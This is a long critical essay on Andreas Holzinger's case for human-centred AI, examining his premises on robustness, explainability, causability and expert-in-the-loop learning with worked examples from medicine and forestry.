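# Andreas Holzinger's case for human-centred AI as the route to trustworthy AI

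## What Holzinger argues and how the argument has changed

Andreas Holzinger is an Austrian computer scientist who works on human-centred AI, by which he means AI that keeps people in control and fits human values, ethical principles and law. He mainly argues that AI should add to human intelligence, not replace it, in areas that affect human life, such as medicine or farming. He says people can rightly trust such AI when its results hold up under disturbance and experts can find out how it reached them. A human expert can sometimes help with both.

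Holzinger came to human-centred AI from cognitive science. His profile at TU Graz (Graz University of Technology) lists a 1998 doctorate from Graz University on a topic in that field, and a 2003 habilitation in computer science (the Austrian licence to teach as a professor). He led a research group at the Medical University of Graz and was visiting professor for explainable AI at the University of Alberta in Canada from July 2019 to February 2022. Since 1 March 2022 he has held a chair in "digital transformation in smart farm and forest operations" at BOKU, the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences in Vienna. This is why the expert in his examples tends to be a doctor in the earlier papers and a forester in the later ones.

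### How a model learns, and what it takes for granted

Most of the systems at issue learn from labelled examples. Suppose a clinic has ten thousand photographs of moles, and a pathologist has marked each one benign or malignant. A computer stores each photograph as a long list of numbers, $x$, and its label as a single value, $y$. The model is a formula that uses $x$ to guess $y$. Its adjustable numbers, often millions of them, are together called $\theta$. A loss function, $L(x, y; \theta)$, measures how wrong a guess is, and training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps until the average loss over the ten thousand photographs is low.

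The doctors already know the answers for those photographs, though. What they want is a good guess about the next patient. Holzinger (2021), in *The Next Frontier*, accordingly writes the goal as a low expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(x, y; \theta)\,]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution from which all cases come, including future ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Nobody has all of $D$, so developers estimate this average from their training examples. The usual justification is that the examples are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. They are not independent if the ten thousand photographs show only two thousand moles, five times each. The "identically distributed" condition fails when the clinic buys a new camera, or when another clinic with older patients adopts the model, because the new cases then come from a different distribution. A low training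 loss is then little evidence of how well the model will do on them.

Holzinger objects that real data rarely meet the i.i.d. assumption. He describes them as non-linear, non-stationary, high-dimensional and often noisy. Of these properties, only non-stationarity, meaning that the source of the data changes over time, directly breaks the assumption. Noisy data with many dimensions can satisfy it and still be hard to learn from. His practical objection still holds, however. In *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, Holzinger (2016) had already pointed out that many algorithms need future data to share the distribution of the training data, and that in health care they often do not.

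A black box is a model that gets from input to result in a way people cannot follow. Secrecy is seldom the problem, since anyone with the file can read every number in $\theta$. But a few million numbers do not explain why the model called a mole malignant. A small decision tree is a "glass box" because a doctor can trace the tests it applies to each case and see which one decided the result. Holzinger worries that the most successful models are too complex to read this way.

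### Four premises and a conclusion

Holzinger does not number the steps of the argument. A reconstruction, based mainly on the 2021 essay, looks like this:

1. The most powerful learned models are fragile and opaque.
2. Justified trust in high-stakes uses needs robustness (results that hold up when the input is disturbed or differs from the training data) and explainability (technical means of showing what led to a result).
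3. A human expert can sometimes supply what the model lacks.
4. Someone must be able to understand, confirm or reject a result, and to answer for it.

Therefore AI should be built to complement people.

The first premise is a factual claim about the models of 2021, so it is the one most likely to become outdated. Holzinger's main evidence is the adversarial example, an input that a model gets badly wrong after a change so slight that a person would hardly notice it. The second premise is partly a definition of trustworthy AI and partly an appeal to law, since Holzinger holds that regulation already makes explainability mandatory in fields such as medicine. He does not consistently call the two properties necessary, and also writes that they "can promote reliability and trust", which is a much weaker claim.

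These two premises show at most that the best models do not yet deserve trust when the stakes are high. They leave open who or what should fix the models. Engineers might do it without a doctor's help, and the essay proposes one way to do this, by combining statistical learning with knowledge representations (facts and relations written in a form a machine can use).

The third premise is that a human expert can "sometimes, of course not always" contribute experience, domain knowledge and conceptual understanding. Summaries of human-centred AI easily omit that qualifier. Holzinger gives some hints about when experts help: people have good intuition in problems with few dimensions, and they generalise well from little data. These hints don't give a hospital a rule for deciding in advance which of its systems will gain from an expert's involvement. The qualifier makes the premise easy to defend,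 since a single good case is enough to make it true. But it also means the premise can justify involving a person only in systems where someone has shown that this helps, not in every system.

The argument therefore depends more on the fourth premise than its place in the essay suggests. That premise does not require the expert to make the model more accurate, since a doctor who never improves on a diagnostic model might still need to be able to check and refuse its results. Holzinger says outright that medical professionals must be able to understand, confirm or reject what an AI system decides. The premise's other part, about answering for the result, is more of an inference from his listing of accountability among the dimensions of trustworthy AI and his remark that a person in the loop is a solution "from a legal point of view".

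### From the Carnegie Mellon lecture to the 2016 paper

The source for the earliest statement of the idea is Holzinger's own memory. In an interview for *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, published in the Austrian Science Fund's magazine scilog, he recalls a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University "almost exactly ten years ago" in which he proposed adding human intervention to AI applications. The response disappointed him, and he says researchers at the time wanted everything to be fully automatic.

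The interview is undated but most likely dates from the first weeks of 2022, or slightly later if its biographical note was out of date. This puts the lecture at about the beginning of 2012. The interview lists a preprint whose identifier in the project record of the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) contains the date 12 January 2022. It also gives Holzinger's posts in Graz and Alberta as current, and he left Alberta in February 2022 before starting at BOKU on 1 March.

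In 2011, Holzinger founded an expert network called HCI-KDD, named after human–computer interaction and knowledge discovery/data mining. Academia Europaea's *Andreas Holzinger*, a biography last edited in July 2019, gives the network's goal as augmenting human intelligence with artificial intelligence. If this was the goal at the founding and not a later description of it, the conclusion of Holzinger's later argument was more or less present from the start.

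The 2016 paper is the earliest full published statement of the argument found for this report. Holzinger wrote that most colleagues were working on automatic machine learning, with the "grand goal of bringing humans-out-of-the-loop". He contrasted this with interactive machine learning, which he defined as algorithms that interact with agents and learn better by doing so, "where the agents can also be human". In ordinary supervised learning, people label the data beforehand and check the results at the end, whereas in interactive learning an expert steps in while the algorithm is learning and influences, for example, how it measures the similarity of two cases.

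In the paper, Holzinger argues for involving human experts because some medical problems offer too few examples for automatic methods, or too many possible solutions to search, and an expert's hunches can narrow the search. Trust hardly figures in the paper, though he hoped that involving experts would, as a side effect, turn the black box into a glass box. He acknowledged that there was "little quantitative evidence" that the interactive approach was effective or efficient, and practically none on how the interaction might improve an algorithm. He suspected that automatic methods dominated partly because they were easier to evaluate and so quicker to publish, since experiments with an algorithm can be repeated exactly, which is not possible with human participants.

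### Who coined "human-centred AI"?

The scilog article credits Holzinger with coining the term "Human-Centred AI". This claim is in the magazine's own words, not a quotation from him, and it is doubtful.

Kaluarachchi, Reis and Nanayakkara (2021), in *A Review of Recent Deep Learning Approaches in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, found the phrase "human-centered machine learning" in publications more than ten years old, including one that claimed to have introduced it in work on human-in-the-loop systems. A workshop at the 2016 Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems (CHI) covered the same theme. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology used "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence" for its approach to self-driving technology, and Stanford University opened an Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence in 2019. Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, also used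 the term for products and services that are reliable, safe and trustworthy. A talk notice from TU Wien Informatics announced his book on the subject for January 2022.

Holzinger's own group adopted the label during the same years. In August 2017 the slides of Holzinger (2017), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction*, still carried the HCI-KDD name. By July 2019 the group was called the Human-Centered AI Lab. He may still have come up with the exact words independently, and "machine learning" is not quite "AI", although Kaluarachchi and colleagues treat the two labels as names for one field. But going by these dates, he was one of several people who arrived at the term in the late 2010s, and there is no good reason to call him its inventor, though this does not weaken his argument.

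### From "power steering" to a new colleague

By 2021 robustness and explainability had become central to Holzinger's argument. The essay and the abstract of a NeurIPS workshop talk that year, *Explainability and robustness*, make the same case in almost the same sentences, including the qualifier (NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences). By then Holzinger also used the term "causability" for what an explanation should achieve, defined as the measurable extent to which it gives a person causal understanding in a given context of use. He described the whole programme as a "power steering for the brain" that would combine formal knowledge, statistical learning and one or more people, with human intuition in turn making the algorithms more robust.

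Holzinger's view of human robustness has changed. In 2016 he listed robustness among the open questions about the human in the loop, because experts are subjective and their knowledge may be inaccurate or may not transfer to a new task. Five years later he called people, despite their mistakes, "a robust proxy in decision making". Both views may be true, of different experts or different tasks. But the later essay offers no experiment that would explain the change, only broad observations about how well people generalise.

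Holzinger gave his inaugural lecture at BOKU on 7 November 2022. In the abstract, reproduced in SBA Research's *Inaugural lecture Andreas Holzinger*, he calls for AI with "Hausverstand", an Austrian word for common sense, and speaks of "complementing – not replacing" human intelligence. He says a human expert, such as a forester, can "often" bring experience and conceptual understanding. The word "often" is weak evidence that his argument had changed, because the University of Stuttgart's announcement of much the same talk, which he gave online in December 2023, returned to the earlier wording, "sometimes - not always, of course".

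The call for Hausverstand, or common sense, is in tension with the third premise. If the expert is there to supply the common sense that the model lacks, a model with its own common sense needs the expert less. Holzinger wants both the expert and such a model, but as models improve in this way, the case for keeping a person involved would rest increasingly on the fourth premise.

Holzinger's later texts give more attention to whether humans can control AI. *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, an editorial he wrote with fellow editors, treats human oversight as increasingly difficult. It appeared online in December 2024 and in print in March 2025. In 2021, explainability and robustness were meant to "ensure that humans remain in control", but the editorial's title raises the question of whether such control is still possible. His current BOKU profile, *Andreas Holzinger*, adds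 "controllable" to the qualities AI should have.

*Research Frontiers in Machine Learning & Knowledge Extraction*, a research agenda that Holzinger co-wrote and published on 29 December 2025, departs furthest from the early picture. It compares the AI systems of the future to "a new member of your research lab" who helps to produce knowledge while people oversee the work. Such a colleague proposes directions, whereas power steering adds force to a turn the driver has already chosen. Human-centred AI, once the name of the whole programme, is now one part of the eighth of ten research frontiers, under trustworthy and responsible AI. Because the agenda has several authors from several institutions, it does not reflect Holzinger's views alone, and some of the shift in tone may come from his co-authors.

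Holzinger's criticism of learned models has barely changed. The agenda still lists the same faults: they pick up correlations without causes, become unreliable when the data change and are hard to interpret. But the person's job has changed, from helping an algorithm to learn in 2016 to overseeing a system that does a growing share of the work. The place in the loop is also no longer reserved for people. The FWF's list of results from Holzinger's project on explainable AI includes a 2025 paper entitled "LLM in the Loop", which refers to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The 2016 definition already allowed for this, since it said only that the agents *can* be human.

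## Robustness and explainability as conditions of trust

A doctor who trusts a diagnostic model expects it to be right and is willing to act on its output. That trust can be mistaken, because whether the model is trustworthy depends mainly on how often it is wrong and in which cases. Holzinger's second premise concerns *justified* trust, so robustness and explainability have to make a system more trustworthy, or at least help people find out whether it is, rather than just reassure doctors.

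In the 2021 essay, Holzinger defines trust and trustworthiness separately but then doesn't keep them distinct. He calls trust a belief or assessment that is "always subjective", but a few lines later its "basic factors" include dependability and reliability, which are properties of whatever a person trusts. He then objects to misclassifications because they "do not contribute at all to trust building", and concludes that explainability can "promote trust in AI". Both remarks are about how users will react. A manufacturer could also promote trust with a reassuring voice or a famous hospital's logo, without making the model any safer.

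Holzinger also appeals to authority, writing that the European Union has declared robustness and explainability "definitely the most important properties for future trustworthy AI". His source is Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020), *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, a technical report from the European Commission's science service. A notice on its opening page states that it implies no policy position of the Commission. Hamon and colleagues call the two properties "key elements for a future regulation", but they also reproduce, without ranking them, the seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by the Commission's expert group. Robustness is one of the seven, and explainability is part of another, transparency. The other five are human oversight, privacy, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The report therefore contains no such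 declaration by the EU, and Holzinger's premise has to be justified on technical grounds.

### How a tiny change can flip a result

Ordinary training aims at a low average loss. A model can achieve this and still fail badly on inputs that are almost identical to ones it gets right. Holzinger therefore gives a stricter goal for robust models, which is to keep this quantity low:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

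Here $\delta$ is a disturbance added to the input, and $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances that the model should withstand, for example all those that change no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. For each case, the maximum selects the most harmful disturbance. Somebody has to choose $\Delta$. A slightly brighter photograph of a mole should get the same diagnosis, but one in which the mole has a different outline perhaps should not. Holzinger treats the choice as a question for an expert in the field, which seems right.

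Finding the worst disturbance exactly is hard for a large network. The fast gradient sign method is a quick approximation:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y; \theta)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so the method moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction makes the model more wrong. It does not change $\theta$, which training adjusts to lower the loss. Holzinger's version of the formula omits the step size $\varepsilon$ and sets the disturbance equal to the sign. Taken literally, that would shift each pixel by a whole unit, which would destroy the picture on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

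A simple model shows why such small shifts can do so much. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and calls the mole malignant if the total is above zero. A benign mole scores −3. Now shift every pixel by 0.01, which is 1% of the scale. If each shift has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.001 to the score, and together they add

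$$10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 10.$$

The score is now 7, so the model classifies the mole as malignant. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of them cancel out. The typical change is then $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.001 = 0.1$, and the score stays close to −3. The aligned shifts change the score a hundred times as much, although no pixel changes by more than it does with random signs. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is larger for a photograph with millions of pixels.

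The example also shows why Holzinger is wrong to describe adversarial examples as "salt-and-pepper noise". Such noise turns scattered pixels black or white at random. If it changed 100 of the 10,000 pixels by 0.5 each, the score would typically move by about 0.5, and a doctor would see the specks. An adversarial disturbance is faint, is not random and usually affects most of the picture.

A dusty lens or a cheap sensor can produce random noise, but it is very unlikely to produce 10,000 shifts that all line up with the model's weights, so somebody normally has to search for those. Adversarial examples therefore show that a model judges moles differently from a doctor, but they give little evidence of how often it will be wrong in a clinic where nobody is attacking it. Holzinger briefly mentions that common faults such as random noise, blurring and changes of contrast can also make image models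 much less accurate, which is better evidence on that question.

### Easy questions in late 2026

Holzinger's examples are image classifiers from the 2010s, and models have improved a lot since then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, is a more recent test. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

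On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average was 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Some of this drop is expected, since a system that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to a hospital that runs a model on every patient.

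Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and these figures do not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. In another test of visual perception, *HumanSightBench* (2026), accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. These results suggest that general progress has not yet solved Holzinger's problem, because moles, tissue samples and forests all reach a model largely as images.

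Neither test used adversarial disturbances, and both examined general-purpose models, not products trained for one medical task. They still support a narrower version of the first premise. The best models now rarely get an easy question wrong, but getting one right does not guarantee that they will get a close variant right. Leading models had more trouble with easy questions in early 2025, when *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* reported that almost all of them made mistakes on almost every simple benchmark, even after the researchers had removed the faulty questions.

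### From heat maps to causability

The usual way to explain an image model's result is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that contributed to it. The simplest kind again uses a gradient, here to measure how much the model's output would change if a given pixel changed. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and divides it among the neurons one layer back, then repeats this until every pixel has a share. For the 10,000-pixel model, all the weights are the same size, so a gradient heat map would be one flat colour, which would describe the model correctly but be no use to a doctor.

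Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, calls such methods "excellent pre-processing steps" but does not think they go far enough. A heat map shows where the model found something relevant, but not what it found or whether that thing causes the disease or merely tends to accompany it.

In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (2019), Holzinger, Langs and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis of an inflamed, fatty liver. The pathologist gave about a dozen findings, including fat in an estimated 30% of the tissue and some swollen liver cells surrounded by white blood cells. He judged that the pattern fitted damage from alcohol and asked about the patient's drinking. A heat map might have marked the same cells, but it would not have labelled the swelling or led to a question about alcohol.

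Holzinger and colleagues introduced causability to capture this difference. They modelled the term on usability, and it has the same three parts: the effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction with which a person reaches a given level of causal understanding. By their definition, causability depends on the person, the explanation and the context, although they call it "a property of a person". The same heat map could have high causability for a pathologist and none for a patient. They admit that experts often cannot explain their own decisions, which makes it harder to insist that a machine must always explain its decisions.

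### The System Causability Scale

To measure causability, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, adapted a well-known usability questionnaire from the 1980s. Their System Causability Scale has ten statements, which a user rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In shortened form, they are:

1. The data included all relevant known causal factors in enough detail.
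2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work.
3. I could change the level of detail.
4. I did not need support to understand the explanations.
5. The explanations helped me to understand causality.
6. I could use the explanations with what I already knew.
7. I found no inconsistencies between explanations.
8. Most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly.
9. I did not need further references, such as medical guidelines.
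10. I received the explanations in a timely and efficient way.

The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, so it runs from 0.2 to 1. A user who is neutral about everything gives 0.6.

In the paper's only example, one doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham risk tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. The doctor gave six statements a 5, one a 4 and three a 3, including the first statement, about causal factors. The ratings add up to 43 out of a possible 50, so the score is 0.86. The example shows how to calculate a score but hardly tests the scale, because there was only one rater and no second tool for comparison. The Framingham tool also relies on a few familiar risk factors, unlike the black boxes that made causability seem necessary.

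The bigger weakness is that the scale relies on people's own reports of whether they have understood, with no test of their understanding. A doctor who has confidently misread a heat map can give the fifth statement a 5. The usability questionnaire alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, which helps to catch people who agree with everything, but on this scale agreement always raises the score. Holzinger and colleagues mention a different limitation, that the steps between ratings may not be equal, and say that an evaluation study was under way.

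Other researchers soon used the scale in practice, including in *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations* (2022), a study of a web tool for the prognosis of tongue cancer. Three reviewers checked the questionnaire before it went out to participants. Their agreement suggests that the questions were clear, but it is not evidence that people with high scores understand a model better or know when to overrule it. As it stands, the scale measures something closer to trust than to trustworthiness. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022), a survey of the field, raises the further doubt that even a good measure of causability may not help doctors decide, for example, what a treatment would change.

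### Should anyone explain a black box?

Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, thinks that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation produced afterwards by a second program only approximates the black box, so it can be wrong about the case a doctor is considering. An interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation, because people can see from the model itself how it reaches a prediction.

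Holzinger replies that following Rudin's advice is "not an option", because it would mean giving up the best-performing methods. But in an earlier paper, he and his colleagues describe a counterexample from Caruana and others, whose models add up a separate contribution from each factor or pair of factors, so that a doctor can inspect each contribution. With data on hundreds of thousands of patients, these models were about as accurate as the best opaque ones. Rudin's advice therefore looks sound for hospital records, where the inputs already mean something to a doctor. Holzinger's reply is stronger for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

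Even there, he later made a partial concession. The Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin* (2021) collects German-language reactions to a *Science* article in which Babic and colleagues warned against explanations from medical AI. Asked what regulators should require, Holzinger said that developers should justify using a black box at all, for example by comparing its performance with that of other models. This puts the burden of proof on developers, roughly as Rudin wants.

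A second objection is that proven accuracy can be enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), and medicine offers plenty of support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In the same Science Media Center collection, the medical ethicist Robert Ranisch says that a patient in doubt would surely prefer a more reliable diagnosis to a more explainable one, although he thinks some transparency is still necessary in most cases.

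Holzinger's best answer comes from his point about data. A trial proves accuracy only for the patients and cameras it included. If most of the malignant moles in the photographs had a ruler next to them, a model could learn to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy and pass every test that used photographs from the same clinic. A heat map might reveal this before another clinic bought the model. This supports giving explanations to developers and inspectors, who can examine thousands of cases and run new tests, but it does not show that a doctor needs one for each patient. Holzinger's legal argument for tracing errors is a separate matter.

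Explanations of single cases may even do harm, as Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues objected in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Ute Schmid, a computer scientist who works on interpretable medical AI, likewise told the Science Media Center that explanations can create unjustified trust and tempt people to approve a decision without proper scrutiny. She added that some methods don't guarantee that the explanation matches what the system did. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (2023) describes how this could happen. Pathologists can read what they already expected into an ambiguous explanation, and a misleading one can attribute the result to a plausible feature that played no part in it.

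Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. When the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, it fell by 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The heat maps did not reduce accuracy further, so the result does not confirm Schmid's fear. But they mostly failed to show clinicians when *not* to rely on the model, which is necessary for justified trust. This is only one experiment, and clinicians with more training or better explanations might do better.

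Explanations may improve as researchers learn to interpret the inner workings of neural networks. If they could show that most neurons in a medical image model each have one main function, "black box" would be too strong a term for the model, and inspectors could look directly for a neuron that detects rulers. But a doctor with ten minutes per patient would still need someone to turn thousands of neurons into a reason she could check, so Holzinger's distinction between explainability and causability would largely hold.

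The second premise is therefore easier to defend for robustness than for explainability. Nobody should rely on a diagnosis that changes when a different camera takes the image. Explainability often helps people find faults, but a model can deserve trust without being explainable if people have tested it thoroughly under the conditions in which they use it.

### Robust, explainable and wrong

A model can be robust and explainable and still give the wrong results. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it most. Its records don't measure need, so the developers train a model to predict how much each patient's treatment will cost. The model uses a short formula that any nurse can follow, and small errors in the data hardly affect the ranking. But some patients have cost little, however ill they were, because they could rarely get to a doctor. The model consistently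 puts them near the bottom of the list.

Neither property rules this out. The worst-case loss compares the model's prediction with the label $y$ under every permitted disturbance, but it doesn't test whether $y$ is the right thing to predict. Greater robustness would only make the bad ranking more stable. Explainability helps more, since anyone who reads the formula can see that it predicts cost. But to object to it, a reader would have to know that patients who cost little to treat are not always healthy, and they could not learn that from the formula or the hospital's records. Holzinger does not claim that the two properties are sufficient, and his list of requirements for trustworthy AI also includes fairness and accountability.

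## What a human expert adds to a learned model

Holzinger's third premise is that experts can sometimes supply knowledge that a model lacks. For example, a nurse who knew that some patients could rarely get to a doctor would see what was wrong with the hospital's list. This premise is weaker than the claim that experts will always improve a model's results, or the claim that they should stay involved even if they don't.

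### What experts know that a model may not

Holzinger writes in the 2021 essay that people generalise well from little data and adapt quickly to change. They can make sense of a new combination of familiar concepts, even one that would be very unlikely in the training data. They can also infer causes from a few observations, because they already know which kinds of causes are likely. *Research focus on Human-Computer-Interaction for Medicine and Healthcare*, the Medical University of Graz's description of his team there, adds implicit knowledge to these strengths. This fits his remark that experts often cannot explain their own decisions.

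His strongest wording comes from a paper on farming and forestry. Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI*, write of a farmer's or forester's experience and conceptual understanding that "no AI can do this", although his usual "sometimes" returns later in the paper. They also name a precise point at which an expert's knowledge could enter, using Bayes' rule:

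$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

Here $D$ is the observed data, and the prior $p(\theta)$ is how plausible each setting of the model was before anyone saw the data. An experienced forester may be able to estimate the prior in a moment.

The same rule works for a single patient. One of Holzinger's examples of a rare disease is CADASIL, an inherited cause of strokes that affects about 5 people in 100,000. Suppose a pattern on a brain scan appears in 90% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. If we know only that someone's scan shows the pattern, the chance of CADASIL is still less than half a percent. But a doctor who knows that the patient's mother has the disease starts from 50%, the chance that a child inherits it, and arrives at about 99%.

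The doctor's context makes a big difference here, but a model could do the same calculation if someone entered the family history. Some of what Holzinger calls context is therefore information that nobody gave the model, and the claim that "no AI can do this" is too strong for that part.

### Acting during learning

The 2016 paper compares four pipelines, which differ in where people act. Applied to the photographs of moles, they look like this:

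| Pipeline | Before learning | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Unsupervised | Nobody labels the photographs | The algorithm groups similar ones | An expert checks the groups |
| B. Supervised | Experts label the photographs | The algorithm learns to predict the labels | An expert checks the predictions |
| C. Semi-supervised | Experts label some photographs | The algorithm extends the labels to similar ones | An expert checks the labels |
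| D. Interactive | Experts may prepare the data | An expert changes how the algorithm measures similarity or error, step by step | An expert checks the result |

The interactive pipeline is the only one in which an expert can respond to the algorithm's intermediate results. Suppose the algorithm groups moles by the irregularity of their outline and the brightness of the photograph. Moles P and Q differ by 1 in outline and 3 in brightness, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$. P and R differ by 2 in outline and 0 in brightness, so their distance is 2, and the algorithm groups P with R. A dermatologist notices that the groups reflect the lighting and tells the algorithm to ignore brightness. P is then closer to Q, at a distance of 1, than to R, at a distance of 2.

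This instruction changes the comparison of all ten thousand photographs, whereas a new label would have corrected only one. If the expert were mistaken, the error would also affect all of them. The developers could also have removed brightness at the start, but only if they had foreseen the problem.

Holzinger traces interactive learning partly to preference learning, in which a person sees two items, $r$ and $c$, and picks the better one. If $f$ is how much the person values an item and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in each judgement, the chance of picking $r$ is

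$$P(r \succ c) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(r) - f(c)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two equally good items give 50%, and the chance rises towards 100% as the gap in value grows. From many such choices, an algorithm can estimate $f$ without anyone having to write it down.

Developers of chatbots use a similar idea, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's preferences between answers into a reward that training increases. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) classes both this and interactive machine learning as human-in-the-loop methods. The success of chatbots is good evidence that people can usefully shape a system while it learns. But the people who compare answers mostly tell the system what they want, rather than something about a disease that it could not have learned from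 data.

### What-if queries and the counterfactual graph

By 2021 Holzinger had a more detailed proposal for medicine, in which a doctor questions a model and then corrects it. It concerns models that learn from graphs, for example a network of genes with links between those that interact. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. The doctor asks a what-if question, such as whether the model would still predict a heart attack if the patient did not smoke.
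2. An algorithm finds similar patients with a different outcome and copies their values into the patient's record until the prediction changes.
3. It stores the changes as a path. Many such paths together form a counterfactual graph, in which the nodes are features and the edges show how they combine.
4. Another program condenses a large set of decision trees into a single tree that the doctor can read.
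5. The doctor edits the counterfactual graph and studies how the tree changes.
6. The edits lead to rules for revising the model's input graph, by adding or deleting a link or changing its weight.

Suppose the model predicts a heart attack for a 60-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 160. Replacing the blood pressure with a healthier patient's value of 130 does not change the prediction, but also replacing "smoker" with that patient's "non-smoker" does. These two changes, in that order, form the path. Changing the age to 40 might have changed the prediction in one step, but the patient cannot become younger. Holzinger therefore requires that the changes have a real chance of occurring in practice. Taking values from real patients helps, though a combination of values can be unrealistic even if each value is realistic.

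A bigger difficulty is that the graph shows what would change the model's prediction, which may not change the patient's health. If patients on a heart drug have more heart attacks, a path in the graph could suggest stopping the drug. A doctor would know that people take it because they are already ill, and could delete the link. This is the most convincing use of causal judgement in Holzinger's account, because records of who took the drug and who fell ill may not show which came first or why.

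But the essay describes no trial in which doctors used the method. The method also requires doctors to make their knowledge explicit, which Holzinger says good diagnosticians often can't do. They might do better if they only had to say which two cases belong together.

### Steering an ant colony

In 2016 Holzinger admitted that there was "little quantitative evidence" for interactive learning. Three years later he and his colleagues reported an experiment on the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

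The experiment used an ant colony algorithm, in which simulated ants build round trips and good trips leave more "pheromone", a number attached to each road. With the experiment's settings, the chance that an ant takes a road is proportional to $\tau/d^2$, where $\tau$ is the pheromone and $d$ is the length. Short roads and roads from good trips therefore attract more ants.

Twenty-six students played 95 games in which they steered a snake across a map to eat apples, which represented cities, as fast as possible. Whenever a student reached an apple, the program multiplied the pheromone on the road the student had just taken by five and ran five more rounds of the ant colony algorithm. An ant choosing among three previously equally attractive roads would then take the boosted one with a probability of 5/7 instead of 1/3. The students did not realise that they were influencing the algorithm.

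For each game, the researchers also ran the algorithm without a player. The trips found with a player were on average 2.5%, 1.2% and 2.3% shorter on the three maps, and these differences were too large to attribute to chance. These trips were also shorter than the students' own routes.

This is evidence for a narrow version of the third premise. Before settling on five, the researchers tried doubling the pheromone, which had no significant effect, and several other values, so some of the gain may come from tuning. They did not test whether a simple rule, such as boosting the road to the nearest apple, would have helped as much as a student. Specialised programs can find provably shortest trips through tens of thousands of cities, so beating one ant colony algorithm is a modest achievement. The students were also looking at a map, which required no professional knowledge, so the result is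 better evidence of people's ability to judge layouts by eye than of what a pathologist adds to a diagnosis.

### Why a hint does not make a hard problem easy

The 2016 paper makes the stronger claim that an otherwise NP-hard problem "reduces greatly in complexity" with human help. This confuses the length of one search with the difficulty of the problem as a whole. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of cities, whatever the map.

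A map with $n$ cities has $(n-1)!/2$ round trips, which is about $6 \times 10^{16}$ for 20 cities. Suppose a person correctly names ten roads in the shortest trip, no two of which share a city. A computer can treat each road as one stop that it may enter from either end, which leaves

$$\frac{9!}{2} \times 2^{10} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{8}$$

trips to check. The search is now more than 300 million times shorter. But with 200 cities and 100 correct roads, about $6 \times 10^{185}$ trips would remain. The hints have made both searches much shorter without stopping the explosive growth.

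Hints can also be wrong, and a computer that treats a wrong hint as certain can no longer find the shortest trip. A person who could always supply enough correct hints quickly would amount to a fast method for solving the problem, and there is no reason to think anyone can do this. Holzinger makes a more defensible claim in the same paper, that people can help find solutions that are good enough for the user, though computers can also do this with rules of thumb.

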